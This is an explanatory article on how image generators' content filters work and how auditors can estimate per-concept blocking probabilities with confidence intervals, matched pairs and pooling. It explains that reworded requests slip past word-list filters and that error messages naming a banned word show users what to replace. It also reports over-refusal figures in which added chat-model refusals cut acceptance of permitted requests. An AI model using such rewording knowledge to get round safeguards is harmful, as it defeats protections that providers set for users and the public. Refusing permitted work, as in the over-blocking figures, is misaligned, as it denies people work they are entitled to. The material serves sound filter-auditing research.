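# Measuring which concepts an image generator blocks, and how blocklists fare against reworded requests

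## How image generators screen requests

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Midjourney run generators as online services, and their policies forbid certain pictures, including sexually explicit ones. To enforce these policies, providers add filters, which are automatic checks that can stop a request or hold back a finished image. Many filters use a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or concepts. A concept here is anything an image can show and a policy can name, whether a thing, an act, a person or a style.

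Liu, Khakzar and colleagues observe in *Latent Guard* that little public information exists about the filters in commercial products. An outsider mostly has to work from what a service blocks. A block is any outcome in which the service withholds the requested image, before or after generating it. A concept's blocking probability is the share of blocks among many requests that express it. A sensitivity map is a table of these probabilities with the uncertainty of each. Each entry holds only for a stated mix of wordings, system version and date, because of the route a request takes through a generator.

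### From prompt to picture

Suppose a provider's policy forbids images of cigarettes, and a user types "a sailor on a dock smoking a cigarette". If nothing stops the request, three components handle it in turn. A text encoder, which is a language model, turns the prompt into an embedding, made up of a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. Text with similar meanings gets similar numbers. The image model then starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, while the embedding steers the result towards a dock, a sailor and a cigarette. The image model works on a compressed form of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, in this way, and *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes the same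 three parts in newer models.

The image model receives only numbers, not the word "cigarette", and prompts with similar embeddings tend to produce similar pictures. Text encoders have also grown. ICLR Blogposts' *From U-Nets to DiTs* lists an encoder of 0.34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (December 2022) and one of 8.29 billion for Qwen-Image (August 2025). Stronger encoders can handle more wordings of a request. According to *Lens* (2026), which describes a recent generator, a strong encoder even lets a model accept prompts in languages missing from the captions of its training images. This helps users, but a blocklist of English words can miss such prompts.

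Not every system divides neatly into an encoder and an image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built directly into a chat model. A provider can still check the inputs and outputs of such a system.

### Where a check can sit

In many services the user talks to a chat model, which writes the prompt for the image model. The chat model can decline the request, usually in an ordinary sentence or two. If it accepts the request, an input filter may check the prompt and any picture the user has uploaded before the image model runs. Blocking a request at this stage saves the provider the cost of generating the image.

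Image generators often silently rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the encoder. Providers have a language model expand short prompts because detailed prompts give better pictures. Abdulrahman and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts whose content the model has to infer, and found that a large rewriter raised the share of a prompt's requirements that the image met from 37.7% to 50.8%. A provider can use the same step to enforce policy. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a rewriter that removed the names of public figures and described branded goods in generic terms. Given a prompt for a sailor leaning on a bollard with a cigarette, a rewriter with a rule about tobacco could drop the cigarette. The user would get a picture with no notice of the change, and an auditor who counts only error messages would miss it.

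Rewriting also changes the text available for checking. A prompt that only implies a cigarette could pass a word list placed before the rewriter and fail the same list placed after it, because the rewriter spells out what the prompt implies. Abdulrahman and colleagues train the encoder to supply the implied content itself, so a generator built that way would have no rewritten text for a list to check. Rewriting also adds randomness. Microsoft, whose cloud service rewrote every DALL-E 3 request by default, warns that the same prompt can come out differently each time. If a filter checks the rewritten text, the same request may pass once and fail later, so each concept needs a probability of being blocked rather than a yes or no.

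A provider can also change the image model itself, either by removing pictures of cigarettes from the training data or by training the finished model further until it no longer draws them well. *OPSD-Erase* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from models, distinguishes this further training from methods that calculate new values for the model's parameters directly. Other techniques leave the parameters alone and add a safety term while the model removes the noise. Changes to the parameters matter most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Whoever runs the files can delete the filters around them, and the developer cannot recall every copy, as Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges. According to the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company therefore combines suppression of concepts inside the model with filters that the licence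 obliges users to run unless they review images by hand. Where suppression works, the sailor appears with empty hands, so again there is no refusal to count.

The output filter runs last and examines the finished image. Blocking a request at this stage takes more compute than blocking it with an input filter, because the image has already been generated, but the output filter can detect a cigarette in the picture however the user worded the request. OpenAI gave a similar reason for layering its defences in 2023, when testers of early DALL·E 3 versions found that innocuous words could produce images it wanted to moderate. An output filter that examines the prompt together with the image is less independent of the wording.

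Large services now screen requests at several of these positions at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before a request reaches the generator, a monitor on everything that enters the generator, and a check of the image before the user receives it. The user may not be able to tell which of these acted. Google Cloud gives developers separate signals for a refusal by the model, a blocked prompt and a blocked image.

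### Four kinds of filter

Word matching, the oldest and simplest method, searches the prompt for each term on the list. Liu and colleagues built such a filter for comparison using substring matching, which counts a term as present if its letters occur in sequence anywhere in the prompt. An entry for "cigar" then also catches "cigarette" and "cigarettes", but an entry for "ash" catches "washing machine". Matching only whole words avoids this error but misses plurals unless the list includes them. Both versions compare only letters, so they let through "A sailor with a lit roll of tobacco between his lips", which contains no listed term.

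A filter can instead compare embeddings, so that the list holds concepts and the prompt need only come close to one in meaning. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |u| is the length of u. The result runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that both point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "cigarette" be (3, 4) and the tobacco prompt (4, 3). Their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A prompt for a bowl of fruit at (4, −3) scores 0. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks the tobacco and lets the fruit pass. In general it blocks a prompt if its similarity to at least one listed concept exceeds the threshold.

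The other words in the prompt, such as "dock" and "sailor", also shape the embedding and interfere with the comparison. Liu and colleagues therefore added a small trained layer that gives more weight to the words relevant to the concept being compared. To train it, they had a language model write prompts around forbidden concepts, then rewrite each one with the concept removed, so that a man who "gets murdered" became a man who "gets kissed". Training moved the embedding of the violent sentence closer to "murder" and that of the harmless version further away. The list is used only during the comparison, so an operator can add a concept without retraining. With 578 concepts on the list, the extra computation took about a millisecond per prompt.

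The threshold is harder to transfer from one system to another. Abdulrahman and colleagues measured words as the image model receives them and found that unrelated words had a cosine similarity to each other of 0.47 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's T5-XXL encoder, 0.81 in FLUX.2-klein and 0.91 in Qwen-Image-2.1. A cut-off of 0.8 on those raw values might suit T5-XXL but would flag almost everything in Qwen-Image. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average that all the words share. A provider that replaces its encoder but keeps the old threshold changes which requests its filter blocks.

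Instead of a list, a provider can use a trained classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, then train a model to tell the two groups apart. The model's input never includes the policy, so the classifier learns whatever separates the examples. It is fast and can screen prompts or images. It typically returns a score, which the provider has to turn into a decision. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, for example, describes confidence scores that developers can get for categories such as violence and illicit drugs. If the provider decides to allow cigarettes in historical scenes, it needs new labels and has to retrain the classifier. The labels can also be wrong. OpenAI at first labelled images for DALL·E 3's image classifier according to their prompts, then found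 that prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images.

Language models that reason about a policy take the written policy together with the request or the image, and produce a verdict with an explanation. The provider can add the exception for historical scenes the same day by writing one more sentence in the policy, which isn't possible with a word list. This method takes more time and computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than its open policy-reasoning model, and for some kinds of content it runs small classifiers first to decide what the slower model should examine. The model's explanation is useful to an auditor, but it deserves less trust than a matched word because it is generated text.

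### Coverage, over-blocking and the mix of wordings

Suppose that 100 people ask the provider for a picture of a cigarette. Eighty use explicit wording, meaning that they name the concept by the term on the list. The other 20 use a rewording, a request for the same image without that term. A word filter blocks all 80 explicit requests and, because another entry happens to match, one of the 20 reworded ones. Its coverage, the share of forbidden requests that it blocks, is 81%. (Statisticians call this recall.)

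If 40 people instead use the explicit term and 60 reword, the same filter, still catching one rewording in 20, blocks 40 + 3 requests, and coverage drops to 43%. The rewording gap, which is the blocking probability under explicit wording minus that under rewording, is 100% − 5% = 95 percentage points in both cases. A coverage figure is close to meaningless unless it is reported with the mix of wordings.

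OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) calculates recall over generated images that a grader judged to break the rules. This excludes forbidden requests that happen to produce harmless images, which a coverage figure based on requests would include.

Over-blocking is the opposite error, in which the filter blocks requests that policy allows. A blocklist containing "cigarette" would reject requests for cigarette trousers, which are a narrow cut of trousers, and cigarette boats, which are fast motorboats. The Intercept (2023) reported that Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, asked Midjourney for a fun picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies the organ, but Midjourney had banned the word "placenta".

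Reducing one of these two errors tends to increase the other. Lowering a similarity threshold catches more rewordings of "cigarette" but also blocks more pictures of chimneys, incense and birthday candles. Adding another check can have the same effect. On conversations derived from adversarial testing, OpenAI (2025) reported that refusals by the chat model raised the score for avoiding forbidden output from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for accepting permitted requests much more, from 0.941 to 0.856. Ordinary users write different prompts from professional testers, so the size of that drop may differ in normal use.

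### Why providers use lists at all

Word lists are still used despite their weaknesses. Liu and colleagues say that the lists often fail but also call them "cheap and easy." Searching a prompt for a few thousand terms takes almost no computing power, and writing the list requires no training data.

Lists are also quick to change. In the documentation for its content-filtering service, Microsoft says an edit usually takes effect within five minutes. That speed is valuable when a new name or symbol becomes a problem overnight. Microsoft treats lists as a supplement to its classifiers, for terms specific to a customer's own use, and allows up to 10,000 terms. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described its bans on words about the reproductive system as a temporary measure, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023).

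A blocklist match is easy to explain. Microsoft's service returns the matched term, so a developer can see at once what went wrong. In 2023 The Intercept compared two responses to requests for images related to abortion. DALL-E 2 displayed only a remark that the request might not follow the content policy, while Midjourney's message identified "abortion" as the banned word. Users can dispute a block more easily when they know which word caused it, but they also know which word to replace. One of Google Cloud's error messages for Imagen, its image generator, cites "sensitive words" and suggests rephrasing. That advice helps people whose harmless requests were blocked, and it works equally well for people seeking images the filter is meant to stop.

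Anyone who wants to judge such a filter from its behaviour therefore needs to find out how often the service blocks requests for each concept and how much that depends on the wording.

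## Estimating how often each concept is blocked

A concept's blocking probability is an average over the ways of asking for it. Let c stand for the concept, here "cigarette", and w for one wording. Then

p(block | c) = Σ π(w) p(block | c, w).

The vertical bar means "given". π(w) is the share of requests with wording w, and p(block | c, w) is the probability that the service blocks a request for concept c with wording w. The sum runs over all wordings, whose shares add up to 1. The term "concept-level sensitivity map" appears in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, a July 2026 paper on attacks.

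Suppose a service blocks 98% of the requests that name the cigarette and 17% of those that reword it. If a tenth of requests use a rewording, the overall probability of a block is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.90. If nine tenths do, it is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.25. A provider can estimate the shares from its logs, although these shares will change as users learn which words trigger a block and start to avoid them. An outside auditor has no logs, so it should publish the rate for each wording separately and let readers apply whatever shares they think realistic.

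The overall refusal rate depends on how many of the test prompts name the concept and how many only describe it. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen generators for Sony AI on 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. They wrote nine prompts for each subject, three that contained the name and six that only described it. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50% of all the prompts and about 80% of those with the name, which implies roughly 35% for the descriptions. At those rates, it would have refused about 75% overall if nine tenths of the prompts had contained the name, and about 40% if one tenth had.

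### Drawing up the requests

The plan starts with a list of concepts that the provider's published policy forbids, along with some that it plainly allows. Without the allowed concepts, a filter that blocked everything would appear to work perfectly.

Each concept needs to be tested in several scenes. A cigarette could appear in a sailor's mouth, in a hospital ward or in an ashtray, and a filter might react to the ward rather than the cigarette. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL-E 3 blocked politics-related prompts about countries such as China and Russia at much higher rates than equivalent prompts about Western countries. An auditor who set every political scene in one country would therefore measure the filter's reaction to that country as well as to politics.

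Every scene should appear in an explicit and a reworded version that are otherwise alike. The reworded version is harder to write. Hoag and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, describe each subject, searched the descriptions for the name and its known aliases, and dropped a prompt after five failed attempts. This keeps the name out, but the description may no longer identify anyone. Some of the celebrity descriptions were generic, and the researchers suggest this is one reason the generators produced few recognisable faces from them. A low blocking rate on such prompts is not evidence of a weak filter, because a filter should allow requests that no longer express the concept. One simple check is to show the reworded prompts to people who have not seen the concept list and ask what they would expect in the picture.

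How the prompts are produced can also raise the block rates. Hoag and colleagues warn that text from a language model may trigger filters that rely on language models, and that the labels they added to prompts, such as a character's franchise, gave the filters extra information. To measure what ordinary users experience, an auditor should include prompts that people wrote.

Repeating a request shows how much its outcome depends on chance. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked text models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social topics. They sent a few of the requests to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and "Skilled worker" never. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in any earlier round. Larsen (2025), in *The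 Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small text models under 20 settings each, varying the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) and the temperature (how readily a model picks less likely words). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed outcome at least once. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% changed, partly because the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. Image services add a prompt rewriter and random starting noise, so there is no reason to expect them to be more consistent.

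If ordinary users encounter a filter with randomness on, it needs to be tested that way, even though fixing the seed or lowering the temperature would reduce this variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature unless the lower-temperature system is the one being studied. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, and its average score rises from 67% to 75%.

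The number of repeats must not depend on the results. The prompt-revision study retried a refused prompt up to five times, which makes sense when the goal is to get pictures to analyse. But a prompt that the service blocks half the time will produce a picture within five attempts 97% of the time, so an auditor who counted only the prompts that never produced one would report a blocking probability of 0.03 instead of 0.5. Hoag and colleagues requested a second image only when the first request went through, so their results can't distinguish a prompt that a service always refuses from one that it refuses half the time.

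The auditor should then shuffle all the requests before sending them. If the explicit prompts go out on Monday and the reworded ones on Tuesday, a change to the filter on Monday night will look like an effect of the rewording. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's refusals of articles on Israel's global image rise from 20% to 60%, without any announcement from OpenAI. Chance may explain part of that rise, because they had at most ten articles per topic and sent each one once per round, but the rise is still a reason to keep each run short. The auditor can detect changes during a run by sending the same few control prompts at the start, middle and end. Timing also matters when comparing services. The prompt-revision study used DALL-E 3 in late January 2025 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026, so a difference between their refusal rates could reflect more than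 a year of policy changes as well as differences between the systems.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose the auditor sends 20 explicitly worded requests for a cigarette and the service blocks 17. The estimated block rate is 17/20 = 0.85. This assumes that the log records each outcome correctly and that nothing else in the prompts caused the blocks, both of which must be established separately. If the requests are independent and each has the same chance of being blocked, the number of blocks follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

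The textbook 95% interval for an estimate p from n requests is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that gives 0.69 to 1.01, and no probability can exceed 1. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this problem. It contains every value of the true probability under which the observed count would be unsurprising, and with z = 1.96 its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

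For 17 blocks in 20 explicit requests for cigarettes, the limits on the block rate are 0.64 and 0.95, so the service might block anywhere from about two thirds of such requests to nearly all of them.

| Blocked | Estimate | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.16 |
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.69 to 1.01 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |
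| 85 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.91 |

The rows for 0 and 20 blocks matter most for a sensitivity map, because filters block many concepts almost always or almost never. In those rows the textbook interval shrinks to a point, wrongly implying certainty after only 20 requests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals on 80,000 simulated test sets with known true success rates. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of cases. The textbook interval did so in 92.5% of cases with 100 items per set, and in fewer cases with smaller sets. Wilson's interval remained reliable at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For 17 blocks in 20 requests, the Bayesian interval is also 0.64 to 0.95, so the choice between those two hardly matters here.

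When the service blocks none of n requests, the upper 95% limit on the blocking probability is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. If the true blocking probability is q, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is close to 3/n. Twenty passes are therefore consistent with a blocking probability of up to about 0.15. To show that a filter blocks fewer than 1% of the requests for a permitted concept, an auditor needs about 300 requests without a block. When the service blocks all n requests, the lower 95% limit is about 1 − 3/n.

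A few identical outcomes are weak evidence of how often a prompt is blocked. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, and for 44.0% of those about race. The model blocked some neutral prompts with all three random seeds tried, including one about a bartender who has just taken an order. Three blocks out of three give a 95% Wilson interval of 0.44 to 1 for the block rate, so the bartender prompt might still produce an image more than half the time.

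An estimate of how often a service blocks a concept has to fall when a request passes. A score that only rises can look like a probability without estimating one. Suppose each concept's score starts at 0, moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 after every block, and stays the same after a pass. After b blocks the score is 1 − 0.9ᵇ. A concept that the service blocks 20% of the time will have about 20 blocks after 100 requests, for a score of 0.88. A concept that it blocks 90% of the time will have about 18 blocks after 20 requests, for a score of 0.85. The less restricted concept ranks higher because the auditor tested it more, and with enough requests every concept that the service ever blocks ends up near 1. If s is the current estimate and y is 1 for a block and 0 for a pass, adding (y − s)/n to s after the nth request gives exactly the proportion of requests blocked.

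### Prompts that share a scene

The 20 cigarette requests may not be independent. Suppose the auditor wrote five prompts for each of four scenes, and the service blocked every prompt for three scenes but only two of the five for the fourth. The total is still 17 of 20, but all three passes come from one scene, so a different choice of scenes could easily have given another total.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.) For yes-or-no outcomes, we subtract the overall average, 0.85, from every outcome and add up the differences within each scene. The three fully blocked scenes each total 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, and the fourth totals 2 − 4.25 = −2.25. The squares of these four totals add up to 6.75. Dividing the square root of 6.75 by the 20 prompts gives a standard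 error of 0.130, compared with 0.080 from the formula for independent prompts. The 20 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 7.6 independent ones. Using 7.6 instead of 20 in Wilson's formula widens the interval from 0.64–0.95 to 0.49–0.97.

Adjustments of this size occur in practice. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.9 times on a set of mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. The translated problems are the closer parallel to a sensitivity map, since rewording an explicit prompt is much like translating it.

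With only four scenes, the correction is unreliable. Had the three passes fallen in three different scenes, the same calculation would have given 0.043, about half the naive error, by luck alone. Bowyer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that clustered standard errors still produce intervals that miss the true value too often when data are scarce. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own probability produced intervals that contained the true value as often as claimed. It is therefore better to write many scenes with few prompts in each.

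Using the same scenes for both wordings can make the estimate of the rewording gap more precise. Suppose the explicit and reworded rates each have a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the two sets of prompts have nothing in common, the standard error of the gap is √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. If they share scenes and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to √(5² + 5² − 2 × 0.5 × 5 × 5) = 5 points. Miller calls this reduction "free". It is smaller when the service blocks nearly every explicit request, because the explicit outcomes then vary too little to correlate strongly with the reworded ones.

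### What a full map costs

Estimating a concept's blocking probability p with a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points takes 1.96² × p(1 − p)/0.1² independent requests. This number is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 96. An auditor who does not know p in advance has to plan for 96 requests, although a concept with p = 0.9 would need only 35. The dataset behind *Latent Guard* has 723 concepts, so measuring all of them at 96 requests each takes about 69,000 requests, or eight days if the pictures are generated one after another at ten seconds each.

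Those requests give only an average block rate for each concept. If the auditor does not pair the scenes, measuring the difference in block rate between two wordings to within ±10 percentage points takes up to 192 requests per wording, or about 278,000 in all. Halving the width of any interval takes four times as many requests.

Repeating prompts is a poor way to spend this budget. Miller splits the variance of an average into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from random outcomes on the same prompt:

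variance = (V + R/K)/n.

Here n is the number of prompts, K is the number of times each is sent, V is the variance of the blocking probability between prompts, and R is the average variance between repeats of the same prompt. Repeating prompts reduces only the error from R. In Miller's example, the prompts' blocking probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V = 1/12 and R = 1/6. Sending 96 different prompts once each then gives an interval of ±10 percentage points, while sending 24 prompts four times each, which also takes 96 requests, gives ±14.

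Larsen recommends repeating prompts, but his aim was to find the usual verdict on each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, and he suggests ten tries where settings vary. A sensible plan for a map is to send a random tenth of the prompts several times and the rest once. The repeated prompts show whether a blocking probability of 0.5 means that the service always blocks half the wordings or that it blocks every wording only some of the time.

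### Borrowing from similar concepts

Few auditors can send 69,000 requests. Sending five per concept reduces the total for the map to 3,615, but each estimate is then nearly useless by itself. If the service blocks two of five requests for some tobacco product, the Wilson interval runs from 0.12 to 0.77. However, the auditor also knows how the service treats other tobacco products.

A beta-binomial model uses this knowledge by describing the blocking probabilities within a category with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that two parameters determine. Beta(8, 2), with an average of 0.8, has the same effect on the estimate as ten earlier requests of which the service blocked eight. For the product with two blocks in five requests, adding the new data to these gives (8 + 2)/(10 + 5) = 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.87. This estimate is a weighted average of the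 category's 0.8 and the product's own 0.4. The category's weight is 10/(10 + n), where n is the number of requests for the concept itself, so it falls from two thirds after five requests to one eleventh after 100. If the service blocked 40 of those 100, the estimate would be 0.44.

The two parameters should be estimated from the data by fitting the model to all the concepts in the category at once. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model of this kind for tests made up of several tasks, where it reduces the noise from tasks with few questions.

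Pooling can also hide the gaps in the filter that the auditor is looking for. Suppose the service blocks one concept in the category only 10% of the time. Five requests for it will probably all go through. With the Beta(8, 2) prior, the estimate is then 8/15 = 0.53 and the interval is 0.29 to 0.77, which excludes the true value. The map would wrongly show the concept as moderately sensitive.

The estimate depends heavily on how alike the concepts in a category are. Beta(0.8, 0.2) also has an average of 0.8, but it describes a category in which the service blocks most concepts nearly always and the rest hardly ever. It counts as only one imaginary request, so five passes out of five bring the estimate down to 0.8/6 = 0.13. Fitting a model to enough concepts will reveal such a split, but an auditor who chooses the prior by hand or defines the category too broadly will miss it. The three strictest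 generators that Hoag and colleagues tested refused only 1% to 2% of prompts for company logos but roughly 30% to 70% in each of the other four categories. Pooling all five as "intellectual property" would have made the logo estimates much too high. Explicit and reworded prompts need separate priors for the same reason.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) allows for split categories by fitting a mixture of up to four Beta curves, with the number chosen by a standard criterion that penalises complexity. It uses the mixture to estimate quantities that are poorly estimated from raw counts, such as how often a system would succeed at every one of 60 attempts. The equivalent for a filter is the chance that it blocks a request every time a user retries. Suppose a service blocks each of many wordings half the time and the auditor sends each wording once. About half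 of the wordings then show a block rate of 1 and the rest a rate of 0, which wrongly implies that half the wordings would be blocked five times out of five. The true figure is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Tironi and colleagues gave the model five trials per task and compared its predictions for 60 attempts with estimates from 80 recorded trials. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, against 13.7 for raw rates. On sets of 30 to 53 mathematics problems, it was 6.6 points, against 14.8. Raw rates did better on the mathematics sets when predicting results for no more attempts than the researchers had observed. With 30 tasks and five trials each, the model's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The method therefore suits an auditor with many concepts and few requests for each. It assumes that attempts are independent, so prompts that share a scene remain a problem.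 All the data came from reasoning tests on language models, so it is unclear how well the method would work for image filters.

### Predicting concepts nobody has tested

Embeddings measure the similarity between concepts more finely than categories do, so an auditor can use them to estimate how often an untried concept is blocked. Li, Brown and colleagues (2023) faced a similar problem in *Internet Explorer*, where they built a program that searches the web for useful training pictures. Its vocabulary had 146,347 concepts, too many to search one by one. They computed an embedding for each concept from its name and dictionary definition, then predicted the usefulness of untried concepts from that of tried ones. For example, if a search for "golden retriever" had found good pictures, a search for "labrador retriever" probably would too.

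The method, Gaussian process regression, treats the values of all concepts as correlated random quantities, with a higher correlation the closer two embeddings lie. With a single tested concept the prediction is easy to follow. Let m be the average before any testing, v the variance of blocking probabilities between concepts, e² the variance of the measurement error, y the measured value and r the correlation with the untested concept. The prediction is

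m + r × v/(v + e²) × (y − m).

Suppose that m = 0.5, v = 0.04 and e² = 0.01, and that the measurement for "cigarette" is 0.9. For "cigar", with r = 0.8, the prediction is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.14. For "canoe", with r = 0.1, it is 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.20, almost unchanged from the auditor's starting values of 0.5 and 0.20. With many tested concepts, the same calculation uses matrices. These predictions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it is safer to fit the logarithm of the odds and convert back.

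The regression assumes that concepts with similar embeddings are blocked at similar rates, and word lists break that assumption. Take two names for the same object, only one of which is on the list. Their embeddings are almost identical, yet the service blocks 98% of requests with the listed name and 17% of those with the other. If the auditor tests only the listed name and the correlation is 0.95, the regression predicts a rate of 86% for the other, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The prediction is far too high, and the small standard deviation makes it look precise. Li and colleagues prove that their approach greatly speeds up the search for useful concepts, but the proof assumes that concepts come in clusters whose members are either all relevant or all irrelevant. That may be roughly true for a filter that compares embeddings, but not for one that matches letters.

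An auditor can limit the damage by fitting explicit and reworded prompts separately and by holding back some tested concepts to check how well the regression predicts them. The map should mark every predicted entry as a prediction. Regression is also useful for deciding what to test next, where a wrong guess wastes only a few requests. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind project, defines a model's score as an average over a distribution of inputs, as in the formula for p(block | c), and chooses each new input to reduce the uncertainty of that average as much as possible. The choice does not depend on the answers received so far, so an auditor could draw up a whole batch in advance and still shuffle it. On reasoning, safety and classification benchmarks, the method came within one percentage point of the true score with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods.

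Part of that saving comes from earlier results on other models, which can mislead if the new system behaves differently. Huang and colleagues therefore group models by how they behave, and give no estimate when the new model's group contains fewer than three models. With image filters, results from one company can be a poor guide to another's. In Hoag and colleagues' test, DALL-E 3 refused 24% of the logo prompts, its highest rate for any category, while the strictest generators let almost all of them through.

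### Reading 723 rows at once

Even a correctly constructed 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so about 36 of 723 separate intervals will miss. If the errors are independent, the number will usually be between 25 and 48. The map doesn't show which rows are affected.

Chance variation matters most for the concepts with the highest and lowest measured block rates, because those attract the most attention. Suppose a service blocks each of 723 concepts with the same probability, 0.85, and the auditor sends 20 requests for each. By chance, about four concepts will show 12 blocks or fewer, a measured rate of 60% or less. Someone looking for the lowest rates in the table would wrongly conclude that the service blocks these concepts less reliably than the others. Pooling reduces this error by pulling extreme estimates from small samples towards the rest.

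One remedy is to widen every interval until there is a 95% chance that all 723 are right. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted 5% error by 723, which replaces 1.96 in the formulas with 3.98. An interval of ±10 points then becomes ±20, and keeping it at ±10 takes about four times as many requests. Either is a large sacrifice for a table in which a few wrong entries would do little harm.

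The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is usually a better choice for picking out concepts with a rewording gap. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged concepts below a chosen level, such as 5%. The auditor calculates a p-value for each concept, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real gap, and sorts the concepts from the smallest p-value to the largest. The auditor then compares the kth p-value with a limit of 0.05 × k/723 and flags every concept up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. The hundredth concept, for example, has a limit of 0.0069. Free software can do much of this work. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for evaluations of language models, takes a table of individual results and returns intervals, significance tests or a corrected comparison of many models.

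The flagged concepts then need a second round with newly written scenes. Sending the original prompts again would only confirm how the service treats those prompts. The first round will also tend to overestimate the gap for these concepts, because they were flagged for having a large one.

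## Finding which concept and which filter caused a block

An entry in the map is of little use unless the concept it names caused the blocks. The prompt "A sailor smoking a cigarette in a hospital ward" contains a person, an act, an object and a place, and the service may have blocked it for any of these or for a combination. A provider that misidentifies the cause will edit the wrong line of its blocklist.

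### Matched pairs

The most direct check is to change one concept and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Suppose an auditor sends 20 prompts with a cigarette and 20 copies with a pencil in its place, and the service blocks 17 of the cigarette prompts and 3 of the pencil prompts. The cigarette then raises the blocking probability by 70 percentage points, not 85, because something else in the scenes accounts for the rest. Only the pairs with different outcomes carry information about the change. If the service blocked only the cigarette version in 15 pairs and only the pencil version in one, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about once in 1,900 audits. (This is McNemar's test.)

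Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, wrote paired prompts of this kind for 13 concepts. They were studying concept erasure, which means editing an image model so that it stops drawing something, but their rules for writing prompts suit a filter audit equally well. Each concept has five families of scenes, such as streets, bad weather and close-ups, with four pairs of prompts in each family. The contrast prompt in each pair keeps the scene, framing and sentence structure but replaces the concept with a close relative, so a cat on a busy pavement becomes a dog. Each pair is run with ten random seeds, giving 200 cases per concept.

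Shi and colleagues kept each family whole when they divided the data. They used three families to develop the method, one to set its strength and one for the final test, so a method tuned on streets had to work on close-ups. But one test family provides little evidence, and they call their main results exploratory because test results had influenced some of their choices.

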